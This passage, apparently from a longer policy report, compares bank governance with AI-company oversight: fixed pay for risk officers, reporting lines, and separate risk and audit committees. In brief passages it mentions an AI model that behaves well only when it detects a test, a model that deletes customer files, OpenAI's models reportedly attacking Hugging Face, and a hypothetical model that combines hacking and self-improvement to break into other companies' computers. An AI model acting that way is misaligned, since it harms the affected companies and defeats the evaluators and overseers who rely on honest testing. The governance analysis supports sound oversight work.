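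According to FSB's *Compensation Practices*, the principles for bank pay align employees' incentives with the firm's long-term profitability. The Federal Reserve recognises that this isn't always enough, because shareholders of a bank with government backing may tolerate risks that fall partly on others. An AI company's shareholders might similarly tolerate a danger to the public, so giving risk staff the same incentives as long-term shareholders would not solve that problem.

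Regulators had more evidence that pay mattered than that these particular rules would help. The Financial Stability Forum cites surveys in which more than 80% of market participants thought pay practices had contributed to the build-up of risk before the crisis. These surveys collected opinions about bank pay in general and don't show that control staff judge risks better when a bank pays them differently.

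### Ways to change the package

Paying risk and audit staff a higher salary instead of bonuses and shares removes their direct reward for a launch. But it doesn't affect shares they already own, and it gives them more to lose if the company dismisses them. A risk officer with a salary of $1.65 million has more reason to avoid angering the chief executive than one with a salary of $400,000. A long notice period or guaranteed severance would reduce that pressure.

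A company can also keep a bonus but base it on the risk function's own work. A target for finishing reviews before launch encourages haste, and a target for the number of problems found encourages trivial findings. The company could instead base the bonus on an outside reviewer's judgment of whether the evidence supported a sample of assessments. If the head of research scores the work, he controls the bonus again.

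Deferred awards are paid after more of the consequences of an employee's work have become clear. For senior executives and others who materially affect a bank's risk, the FSB suggests deferring 40% to 60% of variable pay for at least three years. The Federal Reserve considers deferral useful for risks that are hard to measure, such as those of new products, if they are likely to appear before the payment date. AI models are new products with risks that are hard to measure, though some of those risks may appear only after the payment date.

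Clawback is harder to apply to people who check risk. The FSB would have companies cancel unvested awards after losses at the company or the relevant business line. For a risk officer, this would restore the link between pay and profit that the other rules try to weaken. A company could instead recover her pay whenever a model she had cleared caused harm, but this would give her a reason to object to every release and, once she had cleared a model, to hide any later evidence against it. Limiting clawback to misconduct, such as suppressing a test result, avoids these problems.

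An award of fixed cash value is set in dollars instead of shares. The company can pay in cash, or in as many shares as the amount buys on the payment date. If the employee sells those shares at once, changes in the share price don't affect her. She would still lose unpaid awards if the company collapsed, so she keeps an interest in its survival.

Hedging, which means holding an investment that gains when the shares fall, could have a similar effect for someone who already owns shares. The FSB wants banks to make staff promise not to hedge their pay, because hedging removes the exposure to risk that the pay should create. That makes sense for traders, but the aim for a risk officer at an AI company is to remove that exposure. However, shares in a private company are difficult to hedge, and too large a hedge would give the officer a reason to exaggerate dangers.

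Awards can also vest on schedule after an employee resigns or loses her job. Managers then can't threaten her with the loss of millions of dollars in unvested awards, and she can resign in protest without giving them up. The Federal Reserve warns that letting employees keep deferred pay when they leave gives them less reason to stay and can create conflicts of interest. An AI company could still cancel awards for serious misconduct, but the board would have to decide what counts. Otherwise, an executive could call an unwelcome report a breach of confidentiality and cancel the award.

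Limits on when insiders can sell shares aim to curb a narrower temptation, trading on information that isn't yet public. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sold about $43 million of shares on 1 September 2026 under a plan he had adopted on 8 March, according to Infobae's *Satya Nadella, CEO de Microsoft, vende acciones de la compañía* (2026). Such plans work less well for a risk officer, who could hold back a warning until after a planned sale, as she could with a tender offer. Spreading her sales over many dates would make each delay less valuable to her.

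Finally, a board committee can set the pay. The FSB wants large banks to have a remuneration committee that works closely with the risk committee and ensures that pay is reviewed every year, independently of management. Having a committee set the audit chief's pay would go further than the IIA's standards, which leave it to senior management with input from the board. The committee would also have to consider the pay of staff below the top level. Before the financial crisis, according to the Financial Stability Forum, bank boards concentrated on the most senior executives and left everyone else's pay to managers. The committee may still depend on those managers to tell it how well a risk officer does her job.

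### A package that ignores the share price

Several of these measures can work together. Suppose a risk officer earns a salary of $400,000 a year and receives $5 million of shares that vest in equal parts over four years. At the original share price, the package is worth $6.6 million over the four years. All numbers in this example are illustrative. The company could redesign the package as follows:

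1. She keeps her salary and receives $1.25 million in cash each year instead of the shares.
2. The payments continue for the full four years if she resigns or the company dismisses her, unless a board committee finds serious misconduct.
3. The committee decides on any pay rise without considering the share price or the launch schedule.
4. She sells any shares she already owns before she starts reviewing models.

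Suppose the share price changes soon after the grant and then stays at its new level. Over four years, she would receive these amounts:

| Share price | Original package | Redesigned package | Employee's gain or loss from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 80% | $2.6 million | $6.6 million | $4 million gain |
| Stays the same | $6.6 million | $6.6 million | None |
| Triples | $16.6 million | $6.6 million | $10 million loss |

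If the price triples, she gives up $10 million, which the company's other shareholders keep. If the price falls by 80%, the company pays her $4 million more than under the original package, at a time when it may be short of money. Either way, the company needs $5 million in cash that it could otherwise spend on computing power or staff.

Under the original package, a delayed launch that lowered the share price by 2% would cost her $100,000, or $300,000 after the price had tripled. The same delay would cost her nothing under the new package. She could still lose unpaid awards if the company failed, so she would still have a financial reason to speak up about a danger that could ruin it.

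She might reasonably ask for more money to give up the chance of a large gain. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the price will triple, a 40% chance that it will stay the same and a 30% chance that it will fall by 80%. Her shares would have an expected value of $6.8 million. The company could match this by raising the cash payments to $1.7 million a year. If the price tripled, she would still be $8.2 million worse off than with shares. If it stayed the same, the company would pay $1.8 million more than under the original package. She might accept less than $1.7 million a year because the cash is much safer.

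The package works only if the company sticks to it. If the share price triples in the second year and the committee raises her payments to match what her colleagues now earn, she will expect the same next time, and her pay will again depend indirectly on the share price.

### Linking executives' pay to safety

A company can also make part of its executives' pay depend on safety, because changing how it pays risk staff doesn't change what executives gain from a launch.

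After high-profile breaches, Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would link senior leaders' pay to security. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* from that year describes a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative, to keep improving its protection against cyberattacks. The pay link covers cybersecurity, not the dangers of AI models, although the two overlap when attackers try to steal model weights.

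Microsoft's October 2026 proxy statement shows that chief executive Satya Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million because of weaker Xbox revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* reports that all the other divisions met or beat their targets. Ordinary revenue targets therefore still visibly affected his pay. A letter from Microsoft's compensation committee the year before, quoted by Windows Central, listed security with innovation and quality as ways to "drive long-term growth". If a board values a safety goal mainly for its contribution to growth, that goal may not count for much when the two conflict.

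The size of the reward also matters. Nadella received $77.5 million in stock awards and a $10.3 million cash bonus, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. After his September sale, he owned about 918,000 Microsoft shares directly or through trusts, according to Infobae. They were worth roughly $456 million. Losing his whole cash bonus would have cost him about as much as a 2.3% fall in the share price. For an AI company's chief executive with a similar stake, a safety score that decided part of the bonus would rarely outweigh the effect of a major launch on the value of their shares.

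A safety score can also give executives a reason to distort safety information. If the score counts serious incidents, they benefit when staff report fewer of them or classify them as minor, and if it depends on test results, they benefit from easier tests. The Federal Reserve warns that employees may try to influence the risk measures that determine their pay, and that this can damage information the organisation uses for other purposes.

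If an AI company ties bonuses to safety measures, its own risk staff would often produce those measures. Suppose the head of research receives a $1 million bonus if there are no serious incidents that year. In December, a model deletes a customer's files, and the risk officer has to decide whether the incident was serious. Her decision directly affects his pay, so he has a new reason to pressure her. An outside assessor could score the incidents instead. The board could also keep the power to cut the bonus for problems the score missed.

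### Objections to fixed pay

Fixed pay could make it hard to recruit good people. A tripling of the share price is modest compared with Anthropic's almost thirteenfold rise in 18 months, according to Protos' figures. Nobody could have counted on such a rise, but candidates whose friends have benefited from one may not want to give up the chance of another.

Banks had a milder version of this problem. Market participants told the Financial Stability Forum that changes to pay would probably fail unless they were industry-wide and global, because a bank that acted alone would eventually have to match its competitors. Competitors can also weaken the deferral of pay by compensating recruits for the awards they forfeit when they leave their old employer.

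An AI company can solve part of the problem with money. In the example above, matching the expected value of the shares would cost $1.8 million more per person over four years if the share price didn't change, or $36 million for 20 people. A large developer such as Anthropic, which records billions of dollars in stock-based pay expenses, could afford this, but smaller companies might struggle to find the cash.

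A common rule would help more, because candidates couldn't then get shares by taking the same job at a rival. But if AI companies agreed on one among themselves, they could face antitrust claims for coordinating pay with competing employers. A regulator could impose the rule instead, as bank regulators did.

Fixed pay may also lower the status of risk staff. If the share price triples and the head of research becomes far richer than the risk officer, people may see the research job as the important one. The Financial Stability Forum's warning about authority applies here, but it concerns how much control staff earn, not whether they earn it in shares, so a company can address it by paying them generously in cash. However, the chance to earn equity again would make a later research job more tempting to the risk officer, and hoping for one could make her lenient. A waiting period before she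 could join a team she had reviewed would help, but it would also make the risk job less attractive.

Shares give staff a reason to care whether the company succeeds, and a risk officer who owns none could object to every release and lose nothing by it. However, she only advises on releases, and managers will stop listening if her objections are usually wrong. The losses of bank chiefs in 2008 also suggest that a large stake doesn't reliably make people careful. A company that wants to preserve some shared interest could let its risk staff own a stake too small to influence them much.

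Deciding who should be on fixed pay is harder when safety researchers work inside the training team, as supporters of integration prefer. Paying them differently from their teammates could cause resentment and discourage researchers from taking safety work. The company could limit fixed pay to the staff who sign assessments and the auditors who check them. But the researchers who design and run the tests would still own shares, and they could soften a result before it reached anyone on fixed pay.

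## Whether it matters to whom risk and audit chiefs report

A risk officer on fixed pay still depends on her boss. If she reports to the chief executive, he may be keen to release the model she is assessing. Even if he never tells her to change a finding, he controls much of what she needs to do her job, and he can make it harder for ordinary business reasons, without meaning to silence her.

### Weakening a check without giving an order

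A chief executive who oversees the risk team can influence its work most simply through the budget. Suppose a team of 12 people assesses three models a year, which gives it 48 months of staff time for each model. The company then starts releasing six models a year, but the chief executive is limiting hiring everywhere and keeps the team at 12. It now has 24 months for each model and has to drop some tests. The chief executive also decides promotions, and the risk officer may notice that he tends to promote people who help launches go smoothly.

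A board committee can remove some of this pressure by setting the budget itself, as audit committees do for outside auditors. Directors won't know how much testing is enough, so they could ask the risk officer each year which tests she dropped and why. They could also have a say in her next job.

Reports can lose important details before they reach the board. Suppose the risk team finds that attackers got past a model's safeguards in 4 of 20 attempts, and that it had no time to try two other kinds of attack. The chief executive's staff cut the 12-page memo to one slide, which says that the safeguards stopped 80% of attacks and that more testing is planned. The slide is accurate, but the directors don't learn that two kinds of attack are untested. The risk officer could tell them in a private session without other managers present. These sessions work best on a fixed schedule, because asking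 for one would alert the chief executive that she has a complaint.

Reorganisation can weaken a risk function even if everyone keeps their job. The chief executive might move the staff who study biological risks to one research team and those who study hacking to another. They may work better closer to the experts, but nobody would then have the job of considering all the dangers together. A rule that only the board can remove the risk chief wouldn't prevent this, because she would keep her title. For that, the board would also have to approve any change that took away her staff or duties. Some boards do control removal, as with the privacy compliance officers whom Meta had to appoint under a 2019 US order.

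Finally, the chief executive can be slow to replace a risk chief who leaves. Good candidates are hard to find, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is deliberate. A deputy may fill in, but one who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the chief executive, who will choose the replacement. Requiring board approval of appointments doesn't help much, because directors can't approve anyone until the chief executive proposes a candidate. They would need the power to run the search themselves or to name a temporary chief within a few weeks.

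These safeguards can isolate a risk chief. If she deals only with directors, she may hear about a new model late because the executives planning it no longer talk to her. US bank law tries to avoid this. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the chief risk officer of a large bank must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. An AI company could do the same, whatever it calls the post (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer).

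### Bank risk officers in the 2008 crisis

The most direct evidence on reporting lines comes from US banks. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how banks organised risk management in 2006 with how they performed in the crisis. They expected chief executives, who wanted growth, to clash with chief risk officers, who wanted to limit the risks taken to achieve it. They therefore expected risk officers to have more power if they reported directly to the board.

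The study covers 372 banks, but small banks rarely published their reporting lines, so this part uses only 85 larger ones. Shares in these banks lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. The figures below compare banks that had each kind of reporting line with the other banks in the group, after adjusting for differences such as size, capital and lending.

| Chief risk officer reported to | Number of banks | Share return | Profit over 2007 and 2008, as a share of 2006 equity |
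|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher | 9.5 percentage points higher |
| Chief executive | 6 | 28 percentage points lower | 16.6 percentage points lower |

All four differences are statistically significant, but having the chief risk officer on the bank's executive board made no significant difference to its share return. This suggests that a risk chief needs access to directors more than a seat on the executive board.

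However, the model used 16 variables to explain the share returns of only 85 banks, and the findings on reporting lines depend on just 13 of those banks. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of reporting to the board runs from about 7 to 41 percentage points, and the interval for the harm of reporting to the chief executive runs from almost nothing to 55. The estimates imply a gap of about 52 points between the two groups, which seems far too large to result from the reporting line alone.

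According to Aebi and colleagues, most banks before the crisis had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually reported to the finance chief. If many of the comparison banks were like this, banks whose risk officers answered to the chief executive did worse than banks whose risk staff were further from the top, which a theory about access to power wouldn't predict.

Aebi and colleagues still conclude that the chief executive and chief risk officer should rank equally and, ideally, both report to the board. They warn that this may reduce a bank's performance in normal times. An AI company could face the same problem, since a strong risk officer would delay some launches every year and might prevent a disaster only once. Share returns don't measure harm to people outside the company.

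### The risk management index

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength of the whole risk function. They studied 72 US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets, and gave each a score for every year. The score, which they call the risk management index, reflects questions such as these:

- Does the company have a chief risk officer, and is that person among its five highest-paid executives?
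- How does the risk officer's pay compare with the chief executive's?
- Do the directors who oversee risk have banking experience, and how often do they meet?

They then compared the index with tail risk, the danger of very large losses. They measured a company's tail risk each year as the average loss on its shares over their worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days. If the shares fell by an average of 6% on those days, the company's tail risk was 6%.

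From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Those with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. In calmer years, the index was not associated with share returns, so investors may not reward a company for a strong risk function until there is a crisis.

An earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), shows the size of the association most clearly. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies' scores vary) in the index went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk, which is a large association. But the draft covered 74 companies over fewer years and measured tail risk on the stock market's worst days instead of each company's own worst days, so the figure may not match the later results.

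This study is more robust than the one by Aebi and colleagues, because it covers many years and doesn't depend on a handful of banks. But it is less specific, because a company could raise its score by paying its risk officer more or holding more committee meetings. The result therefore can't show how much the reporting line matters. It gives more support to the combination of rank, pay and attention from directors than to any one of them.

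### Do careful banks choose strong risk officers?

The main difficulty with both studies is that a cautious bank may avoid risky loans and also hire a powerful risk officer. The officer would then appear to have caused the caution that the bank already had. Aebi and colleagues admit that they had no valid statistical method for ruling this out.

Ellul and Yerramilli examined whether banks that suffered heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 learned from them and strengthened their risk functions. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 scored lower on the risk management index than other banks from 1999 to 2009, and their scores didn't improve faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and influences both how much risk it takes and how much power it gives its risk staff.

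To reduce the problem, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time. A bank's long-standing caution can't explain why its tail risk falls after its index rises, but a change in attitude could. For example, a new chief executive might sell the riskiest assets and promote the risk officer in the same year. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes couldn't explain the whole association. Ellul and Yerramilli still think both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

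A simple comparison can also understate how useful strong risk functions are, if risky banks build them because they need them. Banks with more derivatives trading, or with chief executives whose pay encouraged risk, tended to have a higher index.

A better test is to study banks that were legally required to change their risk oversight. The Dodd-Frank Act required bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare those that had to make these changes with those that had already made them. It also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

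Neither method showed that appointing a chief risk officer reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that it increased risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite similar research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel free to take more risks.

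This result weakens the case for requiring the post, but it is less informative about the reporting line. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted any executive with "risk" in their title and couldn't check whom that person reported to or how much they knew. Some banks may have appointed a powerless officer to satisfy the law. The result also applies mainly to banks near the size thresholds, and risk fell across the industry after the law passed, which could have hidden a small effect.

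The evidence as a whole could mean that risk officers reduce risk only when they have real power, or that banks that give them real power are already careful. In either case, a law that only made AI companies appoint a chief risk officer would probably achieve little. Rules on who can remove the officer and who sets her budget could help if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, a reckless company would probably find ways around those rules too.

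Ellul and Yerramilli could calculate a bank's tail risk from its daily share price. No similar measure exists for the danger of an AI model, so their study would be hard to repeat on AI companies even if there were enough of them.

### Internal auditors who report to directors

In an experiment, 172 experienced internal auditors rated the risk of fraud lower when they reported to the board's audit committee than when they reported to management (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010, *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*). This contradicts the reasoning behind professional standards, which call for internal auditors to report to the board because they are expected to speak more freely to people they don't audit.

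Norman and colleagues propose fear as the explanation, since the auditors saw more personal threats in reporting a high risk directly to the committee. One possible reason is that a warning to managers may lead to a quiet repair, whereas a warning to directors can embarrass the auditor's colleagues and start an inquiry. The directors may also ask why she didn't find the problem sooner. Norman and colleagues conclude that the committee itself can threaten an auditor's independence.

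Reporting to directors can still be better, even if auditors are franker with managers, because managers may not pass their reports on. Suppose, for illustration, that auditors rate a serious risk they find as high 90% of the time when reporting to managers, but only 70% of the time when reporting to directors. If managers pass on half of the high ratings, directors hear about 45% of these risks, compared with 70% if auditors report to them directly. Reporting to managers keeps directors better informed only if managers pass on more than about 78% of the high ratings.

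The experiment also concerned fraud, which implies that someone did wrong. A risk officer may find it easier to report that a model is good at hacking, since nobody is being accused. But audit chiefs at AI companies would often have to report findings such as evaluators skipping a test, which are closer to fraud because they implicate particular people.

Directors can make it more normal to report bad news. They could ask for a rating of every major risk at every meeting, so that reporting a high rating is routine, and they could ask to see earlier drafts. They also need to avoid punishing the auditor for bad news, because a committee that questions her competence after each warning will soon hear fewer warnings.

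But competence does matter. In a 2016 study of large US companies, Abbott and co-authors found that internal audit was associated with better financial reporting only when it was both independent and competent. An AI company could therefore give its audit chief a perfect reporting line and gain little if the audit team lacked competence. In the earlier example of an audit of hacking tests, the auditors had to understand why one attempt at each task was a weaker test than ten. Even an independent audit chief who missed this would have told the board that everything was in order.

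### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had more than $200 billion in assets, so US rules required it to have a chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the post had been vacant for most of 2022, when interest rates rose sharply.

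The review also criticised the bank for tying senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and the share price, with no measures of risk. This gave managers a reason to put profit first. When the bank's own models showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions, which reduced the reported risk but not the actual risk. A strong risk chief should object to such a change.

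The vacancy probably didn't cause the failure. The bank had bought many of its long-term bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it still had a chief risk officer, and most of the damage was done by mid-2022. But a successor who arrived then could have told the directors how large the problem was while the bank still had some time to raise money or reduce its exposure.

The directors were also at fault. According to the review, they didn't get adequate information from management about the bank's risks, and they didn't hold managers accountable for them. A reporting line to the board would have been of limited use with these directors, who could see that the bank had no chief risk officer and could have pressed for a quick appointment or named a temporary one.

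One bank's case can't show how often a vacant post leads to disaster. According to the review, the Federal Reserve's own supervisors were also to blame, because they were slow to act on the weaknesses they found. But the bank was closely regulated and legally required to have a risk chief, and the post still fell vacant. Most AI companies have no such duty, and an AI developer could release several models during a vacancy as long as the bank's.

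### OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and hacking. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" before its planned share offering, and that Sam Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

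OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. They all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026) added the denial to her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, but left the original text in place and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

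Both sides agree that different people are responsible for different kinds of risk, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that "no single team now holds the whole picture", which would matter if dangers combine. For example, a model might be fairly good at hacking and fairly good at improving itself, with each ability just below the level that worries the person responsible for it. Together, the two abilities might let the model break into other companies' computers and use them to train a better version of itself. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain is in a position to notice this, though as head of safety she presumably has many other duties.

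Who has power over Jain matters more than the word "disbanded". If she reports to the executive who took over both research and safety in July, her warnings go through someone also responsible for building the models. OpenAI didn't say in its statement whom she reports to, whether the board would have to approve her removal, or whether she can take a finding to directors herself.

OpenAI had reorganised this kind of work before. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its preparedness team the previous year, to another job in its research organisation. OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and moved the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission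 alignment team*. That team's leader became "chief futurist".

OpenAI may have had a good reason for each of these changes, and nothing in the reports suggests that it made them to suppress a finding. But frequent changes can still weaken oversight. A new leader needs time to learn which concerns the last one raised and what managers promised in reply. Staff may also conclude that leading this work is not a secure job.

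The work itself continued after July. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra show that unwelcome results still reached the people in charge, who accepted them in both cases. The reporting line also has to be good enough for cases where they don't accept the results, and OpenAI's November policy doesn't make clear when a board committee must step in.

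## Whether risk and audit need separate board committees

A warning that gets past the chief executive usually goes first to a board committee. On some boards, that committee also reviews the accounts. Critics worry that the accounts will crowd out everything else. Defenders reply that a separate risk committee takes more of the directors' time and lets the rest of the board stop paying attention to risk.

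### What a combined committee loses

Financial reporting has legal deadlines and warnings about models mostly don't, so a committee that handles both may cut the warnings short. Suppose a combined committee meets for three hours in the week before the company publishes its quarterly results. The directors have to review the accounts, settle a disagreement with the accounting firm over a computing contract, and hear the risk officer's report on a new model. If the first two items take two and a half hours, the risk officer gets only 30 minutes, even though nobody has tried to silence her.

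Sir David Walker examined the governance of British banks for the government after the financial crisis, and the Walker Review (2009) led many of them to reorganise their boards. According to IAS Plus' *Progress post Walker*, he recommended a separate risk committee because non-executive directors on audit committees were overloaded, and because boards needed a distinct group to consider the risks in a bank's future strategy.

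The two jobs also need different people. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends in *Corporate governance* (2026) that audit committees have experience in accounting and auditing, and that risk committees have experience in risk management. A retired finance chief may be very good at noticing that a company has booked revenue too early but have no idea whether a model that solved 54% of a set of hacking tasks was tested fairly.

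Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, trace the difference to the numbers each committee relies on. An audit committee checks figures that the accounting system produces under published standards. The figures that describe a complex bank's risk are estimates of what might happen, and no standard rules exist for producing them. One committee chair told the researchers that the risk committee looks out through the windscreen while the audit committee looks in the rear-view mirror. Evaluations of AI models are more like the bank's risk figures, because directors have no equivalent of accounting standards that sets how many attempts a model should have at each task.

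Finally, a combined committee may have to judge its own work. In the earlier example, auditors of a hacking evaluation found that the company's written procedure didn't specify which version of the model to test. If a combined committee had approved that procedure, the audit chief's finding would show the directors that they had missed an obvious gap, and they would have a reason to treat the gap as a technicality. Members of a separate audit committee who had no part in approving the procedure could accept the finding without embarrassment.

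### The case for one committee

A small board may not have enough people for two committees. If three of a company's four non-executive directors sit on both, the second committee adds meetings but no new people. Some bank regulators accept this. A 2015 code for credit institutions, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Committees of the Board* (2015), requires both committees but lets a board of only five members act as either one. The minutes have to record which committee the board was acting as, so the directors at least have to treat the two subjects separately.

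Even large boards create few committees. Stulz and colleagues point out that Microsoft has no board committee for its cloud business or for Windows, though both earn enormous profits. Directors have limited time, and the whole board remains responsible for decisions even when a committee discusses them first. Committees can also turn into cliques that keep information from the other directors.

The law firm Mayer Brown raised a related objection to Walker's proposals, warning that if a chief risk officer and a risk committee become too prominent, other directors may come to see risk as a specialist subject and stop watching for it themselves. Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) describes a similar theory from the commentator Richard Cassin. He was concerned that separate risk committees had not saved Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank or First Republic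 Bank in 2023, and he suspected that the other directors on each board had deferred to the committee.

Those three failures are weak evidence for the theory. US rules required large banks to have a separate risk committee, so almost any large bank that failed would have had one. The failures do show that having a separate committee doesn't guarantee good risk oversight. Silicon Valley Bank's committee didn't get the vacant post of chief risk officer filled quickly.

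Defenders of a combined committee also argue that its members can see all of a company's controls together. One weak password system might let an intruder alter the financial records, steal model weights and delete the logs that auditors use to check a safety test. Separate committees might each hear about only part of the problem and think it minor.

With separate committees, some problems could also go uninvestigated. Suppose an employee reports that her manager changed a test result so that a model could launch on the date the company had promised investors. The audit committee might see this as a safety matter, the risk committee might see it as a possible case of misleading investors, and each could reasonably wait for the other to investigate.

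Companies can reduce this danger without merging the two committees. The Basel Committee asks them to communicate and coordinate so that together they cover every risk. The committees could meet jointly twice a year or share one member, although that member would have the workload that separation was supposed to relieve. A written rule would also help, for example that whichever committee first receives a complaint stays responsible for it until the other formally accepts it.

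### How bank rules settle the question

Bank regulators generally want the largest banks to have separate risk and audit committees, and give other banks more freedom. Walker's recommendation, as summarised in City A.M.'s *WALKER REVIEW*, covered banks and life insurers in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange.

In a 2010 lecture, *Speech by Sir David Walker*, Walker called "seriously misconceived" the argument that risk should be left to a committee of executives because non-executives couldn't be expected to master a modern financial group. AI companies could make the same argument with more justification, since even the researchers who build frontier models don't fully understand them. But directors don't need to understand every detail of a model to ask who tested it, what the testers left out and what would happen if they were wrong.

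International guidance followed in 2015, when the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* promoted strong board committees and emphasised that directors must give their duties enough time. Under the Committee's more specific 2026 text, the risk and audit committees should each have an independent chair, who may not also chair the board or any other committee. A majority of the risk committee should be independent, even though it only advises. The audit committee should consist entirely of independent or non-executive directors.

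The same text assigns outside opinions on a bank's risk management to the audit committee, although the risk committee oversees that management. This addresses the problem of directors judging their own work. An AI company that copied this arrangement would have its risk committee approve the safety framework and its audit committee receive any outside review of whether the framework worked. This would help only if at least one audit committee member could understand the review.

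The US rule is the strictest. The version in the eCFR makes overseeing risk management the risk committee's "sole and exclusive function", which rules out a combined committee. The risk committee must keep full records, and at least once a quarter it must meet and receive a report from the chief risk officer. At least one member needs experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial company. The chair can't have worked for the bank in the previous three years or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time.

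Article 76 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires a risk committee at banks that are "significant" in size, internal organisation and the nature, scope and complexity of their activities. No executive of the bank may sit on it. National regulators may let a less significant bank combine its risk and audit committees if the members have the skills for both.

Luxembourg's regulator asked whether this meant that every bank in the EU needed at least a combined committee. The European Banking Authority answered that the smallest and simplest banks would probably need neither kind. At the time, nobody had defined "significant" for this purpose, so each country applied its own criteria. (The authority archived its answer in 2021, once its guidelines had clarified the point.)

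| Source of the rule | Banks that need a separate risk committee | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| City A.M., on the Walker Review | FTSE 100 banks and life insurers | Outside this recommendation |
| Basel Committee | Those important to the whole financial system | Strongly recommended, depending on size, risk and complexity |
| eCFR, on the US rule | Bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets | A separate part of the regulation covers those with $50 billion to $100 billion |
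| European Union | Significant banks | Regulators may allow a combined committee |

The European directive also lets the board and its risk committee decide what information on risk they receive, in how much detail, in what format and how often. This power would be valuable at an AI company. In the earlier example, the chief executive's staff cut a 12-page memo to one slide that left out two untested kinds of attack. A committee with this power could require the full memo every time, so asking for it wouldn't look like an accusation.

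### Which side of the size test AI companies fall on

Assets alone would be a poor test of which AI developers need a separate risk committee. A bank's assets are largely loans and investments, so they give some idea of how much damage its failure could do. An AI developer's assets may be mostly buildings and computer chips. An asset test could therefore leave out a company that runs a very dangerous model on rented computing power, and include one that owns many data centres but builds only simple products such as shopping assistants.

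The European criteria fit better because they include the nature and complexity of a company's activities. Stulz and colleagues offer a more practical test, which is whether the accounts contain most of what directors need to know. They argue that a bank that mainly lends to individuals and small firms passes this test and can leave risk to its audit committee, but a bank that trades complex derivatives can't, because its accounts don't contain the relevant figures.

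For a 40-person company that sells a customer service tool built on another developer's model, the main dangers are probably lost contracts, leaked customer data and refunds for wrong answers. Most of these will appear in its accounts, contracts or complaints, so an audit committee could oversee them.

A frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic needs separate risk and audit committees. Its accounts show how much it spent on testing, but not whether the tests would catch a model that behaved well only when it detected a test. Both companies are also large and complex enough to count as significant on any ordinary reading of the European criteria.

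The hardest case is a laboratory of 150 people with a very capable model and a board of five. It needs the expertise of a risk committee but has barely enough directors to form one. The European Banking Authority provides for similar banks, which are not significant but are risky enough to need a combined risk and audit committee whose members have both sets of skills. The laboratory could also form a combined committee, add one director who knows how to evaluate models, and hold separate meetings on safety and accounts.

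Ample capital is a weaker reason for an AI company to go without a risk committee than for a bank. Stulz and colleagues found that in 2006, banks with more capital to absorb losses were less likely to have a risk committee, perhaps because the capital partly substituted for careful risk management. Reserves can protect an AI company's shareholders and creditors from losses, but they can't prevent a model from helping someone attack a hospital, so a rich AI developer still needs the oversight a risk committee provides.

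Large companies that mostly use AI have chosen differently. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given oversight of AI to a specific committee, such as the audit or governance committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). This may suit a retailer worried about biased hiring software, but it is a poor precedent for a company that trains frontier models.

### Whether bank risk fell

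The Dodd-Frank Act required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, which allows a useful comparison between banks that already had one by choice and banks that set one up because they had to. Of the large banks in the study by Stulz and colleagues, 20% had a risk committee in 2003, and more than 90% did from 2014.

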